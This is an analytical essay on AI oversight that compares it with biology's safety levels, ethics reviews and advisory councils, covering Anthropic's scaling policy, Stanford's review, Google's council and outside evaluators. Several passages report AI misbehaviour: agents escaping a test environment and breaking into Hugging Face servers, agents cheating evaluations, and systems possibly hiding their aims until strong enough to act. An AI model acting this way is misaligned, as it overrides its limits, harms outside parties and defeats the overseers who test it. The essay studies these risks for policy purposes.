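David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two risks are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists understand increasingly well. A dangerous AI system could act through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts or politics, few of which were built to withstand it. When Manheim wrote, AI also had almost no equivalent of biology's international weapons ban, its known ways to limit a pandemic, or its standards for reporting disease and handling pathogens.

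One reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have expensive but accepted ways to find an answer, whereas no one can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

Another reader objected to the form of the argument. He said that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, and that an analogy fails only if it relies on a respect in which they differ. Manheim partly agreed. He was willing to call the analogy "often" unhelpful, and he did not object to specific comparisons, such as the lesson from COVID-19 that governments should act early against exponential growth. But he strongly opposed the general claim that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are.

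The objection about form seems right, and it limits how far Manheim's argument applies to oversight. He compares hazards, while the history of the RAC and the ethics commissions is mostly about who asks which questions and who has to answer them. The number of ways AI could attack society matters for whether containment rules would work, but it has little bearing on whether a committee should include an ethicist.

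Manheim also compares AI with biology as it is today, after decades of effort. The scientists at Asilomar had no standards for recombinant DNA either. AI has begun to close some of the gaps he describes, since governments now test models and the EU requires the largest developers to report serious incidents.

His point about verification is harder to answer. The results of Rowe and Martin's mouse experiments stayed useful because K-12 remained the same strain from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a test of one model may reveal little about the next. Unlike a bacterium, an AI system may also interfere with its own test. Häggström describes the fear that a capable system would hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, and NIST's centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

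Manheim raises a difference that matters for self-regulation. Researchers who handle pathogens have a personal reason to follow the rules, because they would probably be the first to fall ill. This reason was weaker for recombinant DNA once many scientists thought it harmless, and it is weaker still for AI developers. If their product discriminates against job applicants or helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the people it hurts will usually be strangers.

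## What happened when AI organisations borrowed biology's forms of oversight?

AI companies and universities have copied biology's safety levels, ethics reviews and advisory councils, but mostly without an outside authority that could enforce them. Most of the AI versions depend on the consent of the organisation they oversee. Few of them require anyone to decide whether a system should be built, and where they do, the developer's own executives usually make that decision.

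| Body | Members | What it can stop | Must it decide whether to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two company staff | Any of the company's models | Yes, as regards catastrophic risk |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Faculty from several disciplines | Grants from participating programmes | Not expressly |
| Google's external council (2019) | Eight outsiders | Nothing | No |
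| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the company's board | The release of a model | No, only whether release is safe |
| Evaluators working inside companies | Staff of outside organisations | Nothing | No |

Some years earlier, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, had described biosafety rules and institutional review boards (IRBs) as possible models for machine learning. Biosafety offered graded safety levels, an internal safety officer and outside audits, while IRBs offered case-by-case review with community members among the reviewers. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned that a practice might exist in another field without being widely used or effective there. Edward Hammond's letters to biosafety committees had already shown why this warning was needed.

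### AI Safety Levels

In biology laboratories, safety precautions depend on the microbe. Scientists can handle the safest microbes on an open bench at biosafety level 1, while Ebola requires level 4, with an airlock and special clothing. Bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set the levels, so a laboratory can't decide for itself that Ebola belongs at level 1.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy included AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company said it had modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Each level was a set of safeguards for models with certain capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew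 more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

Anthropic's safety levels only partly resemble biology's. A level 4 laboratory keeps viruses away from the public, but a company can sell an ASL-3 model to the public as long as it filters what people ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also wrote the levels, tested its own models and decided which level applied.

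The policy changed the company's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet ASL-3, and activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them from the most advanced developers.

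It was harder to tell when a model had reached a threshold. Claude models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

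Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows how easily the company could change its own rules. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, and the company disclosed them, but a university could not have rewritten the NIH Guidelines itself.

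### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought the higher levels might require security that no company could achieve alone.

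Many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

The history of recombinant DNA partly supports Anthropic. The 1974 pause worked because scientists everywhere observed it, and one laboratory stopping alone would have achieved much less. But Paul Berg and his co-signers agreed to postpone their own experiments when they asked others to do the same. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

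Under version 3.0, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it clearly led its competitors, or if all its serious competitors could show that they had catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic could not yet match them. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

The new policy does require Anthropic to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, in a report published every three to six months. No committee had been required to answer this question about the H5N1 experiments before they began. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public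 mission.

The weakness is that the people who answer the question work for the company that will sell the model. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must include outsiders, but no outsider has to agree to Anthropic's ordinary decisions. The policy covers only catastrophic risk. Anthropic handles its other concerns through its rules for users and its research on social effects, so it has a similar division between safety and ethics.

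Later revisions gave outsiders a little more influence. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, according to Anthropic (2026).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met one of its own thresholds, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for closer monitoring of its own AI development, ambitious security research and outside review, but it does not automatically call for a pause.

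On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (making it behave as people intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. The rise is weak evidence, from one morning's trading, that investors do not always punish a short delay. Anthropic itself chose when to stop, however, and it will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to continue.

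### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review looks at harms to society, which an IRB normally ignores. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls that the idea came from an email about a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a Stanford philosopher also on the application, had pointed out that IRBs consider only risks to human subjects.

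To get a grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, researchers must describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and commit to ways of reducing them. A faculty panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may work with the researchers to improve it. The institute releases the money only when the researchers have completed this process.

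Suppose a team wants to detect depression from the way people use their phones. An IRB would ask whether the volunteers understood the study and agreed to take part. The Stanford panel could ask what would happen if employers used the finished software to screen job applicants, and whether the team could make such screening harder.

In its first year, the panel asked the researchers on 16 projects to do more work. All of them said they would voluntarily go through the process again, and 67 percent said it had influenced the design of their research, as did 58 percent of all survey respondents, according to The Stanford Daily. Some of the 16 presumably did not answer the question about design, since 67 percent of 16 is not a whole number. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more kinds of people, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

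These are good results for a new committee, but they measure researchers' opinions of it, and researchers who may apply for another grant have some reason to answer favourably. The results do not show whether the committee prevented any harm. A stronger test would follow the projects for several years and compare them with similar projects that had no review.

The review continued after its trial. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of experience to argue that the National Science Foundation, a large federal funder of research, should promote similar reflection in its own grants. If the NSF made such a review a condition of funding, the idea would reach far beyond one university, but not to companies that pay for their own models.

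Stanford came closer than most AI organisations to copying the part of biology's system that worked, because its review controls funding. But the procedure is mainly for finding and reducing harms, so the panel could help a team improve the depression software without saying whether anyone should make it.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members would advise Google on difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition, but would have no power to block a product. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year.

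More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Members of bioethics commissions could disagree just as strongly, and presidents chose some of them for political reasons. But Congress set the terms of the National Commission and the President's Commission by law, so an unpopular appointment could not end either of them in its second week. Google created its council with an announcement and could end it the same way. Google also had no obvious authority to decide who should represent the public's moral views, whereas an elected government can at least claim that authority.

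Google does not appear to have created another such council. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. An outside council might have commented on that decision.

### Boards and evaluators

Some company committees have more power than Google's council had. In September 2024 OpenAI put its Safety and Security Committee under the board and gave it authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Its chairman was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. All four sat on OpenAI's board. The committee could assess whether a model was safe enough to release, but its task did not include deciding whether OpenAI should have built the model.

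In 2026 companies also began to let outside evaluators work inside them. Previously, evaluators had mostly seen finished models, shortly before release. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing models only shortly before release would not have caught problems like this. Apollo is an evaluator, so it benefits from this argument, but the incident supports it, since the problem arose long before a final test.

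Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Evaluators may not own Anthropic shares. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

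METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. It published the review five days before the filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

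In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator behind them, and banks can't remove them.

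METR's November review is some evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run.

AI oversight also has a technical problem that more independence would not solve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A company may have trained its model to do well on the tests without making it safer. An IBC could at least look up the containment that the NIH Guidelines required for an experiment, whereas AI evaluators have to work out what counts as safe while checking whether a company has achieved it.

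### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most serious dispute about outside evaluation so far is over what a company's staff may tell evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

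The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

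Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an investigation. Outsiders can't judge how serious any breach was because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared. The company wrote the rules, investigated the case and decided the penalty.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside evaluation less useful. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. IBCs depended on scientists in the same way. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches and not to use contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly, but these commitments are also self-imposed.

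OpenAI continued to work with METR, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September.

### One review body or two?

Reformers who want stronger oversight disagree about how much an AI review body should cover. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues for a joint approach. She proposes "safety science courts", in which people from several disciplines would audit models, try to reproduce companies' claims and publish advice. She also wants any system that could affect people's safety or rights to meet basic requirements for testing, documentation and data security.

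Her best argument is that people can cooperate without first settling their largest disagreement. People who may never agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction can still agree that a financial model should resist manipulation. The RAC benefited from similar agreement when it began with gene therapy that most people already accepted in principle. A joint body could also notice when a safeguard against one harm causes another, as methods for reducing toxic speech can.

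Kasirzadeh expects critics to object that fixes for today's systems will not work on far more powerful ones. She replies that aircraft safety also developed gradually, through decades of learning from failures. This is a good answer for frequent, limited harms, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe because regulators might not get the chance to learn from the first one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes narrower legislation, with rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the use of AI to build better AI, and the overall pace of development. One rule would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The argument for such a specialised system is that it needs technical experts who can act quickly, and a wider debate about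 fairness or privacy could delay them.

Bengio and colleagues offer another reason to keep the subjects separate. Their 2025 report covered bias, privacy and copyright, but they limited the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI. They thought careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a United Nations panel with broader interests. This division is reasonable as long as the other body exists and people listen to it. The United States has often had no bioethics commission, and people often seem to have ignored the ethics reports of the Dutch commission COGEM.

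Neither plan clearly makes anyone responsible for deciding whether a system should be built. Kasirzadeh's courts would publish advice. Amodei writes that the question was always both whether and how to build AI, and he considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, which leaves that judgement with the company.

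Anthropic's own policy goes further and suggests that, in the long term, it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether each advanced developer's safety case is adequate. A third party could then tell a company that it was not ready, much as the Food and Drug Administration can stop a trial. But it would still be judging safety, so a company with a convincing safety case could build a system that much of the public did not want. For heritable gene editing, LeRoy Walters and his co-authors wanted a separate commission to consider that kind of objection before the government gave permission. Neither Amodei's plan nor Kasirzadeh's includes an equivalent.
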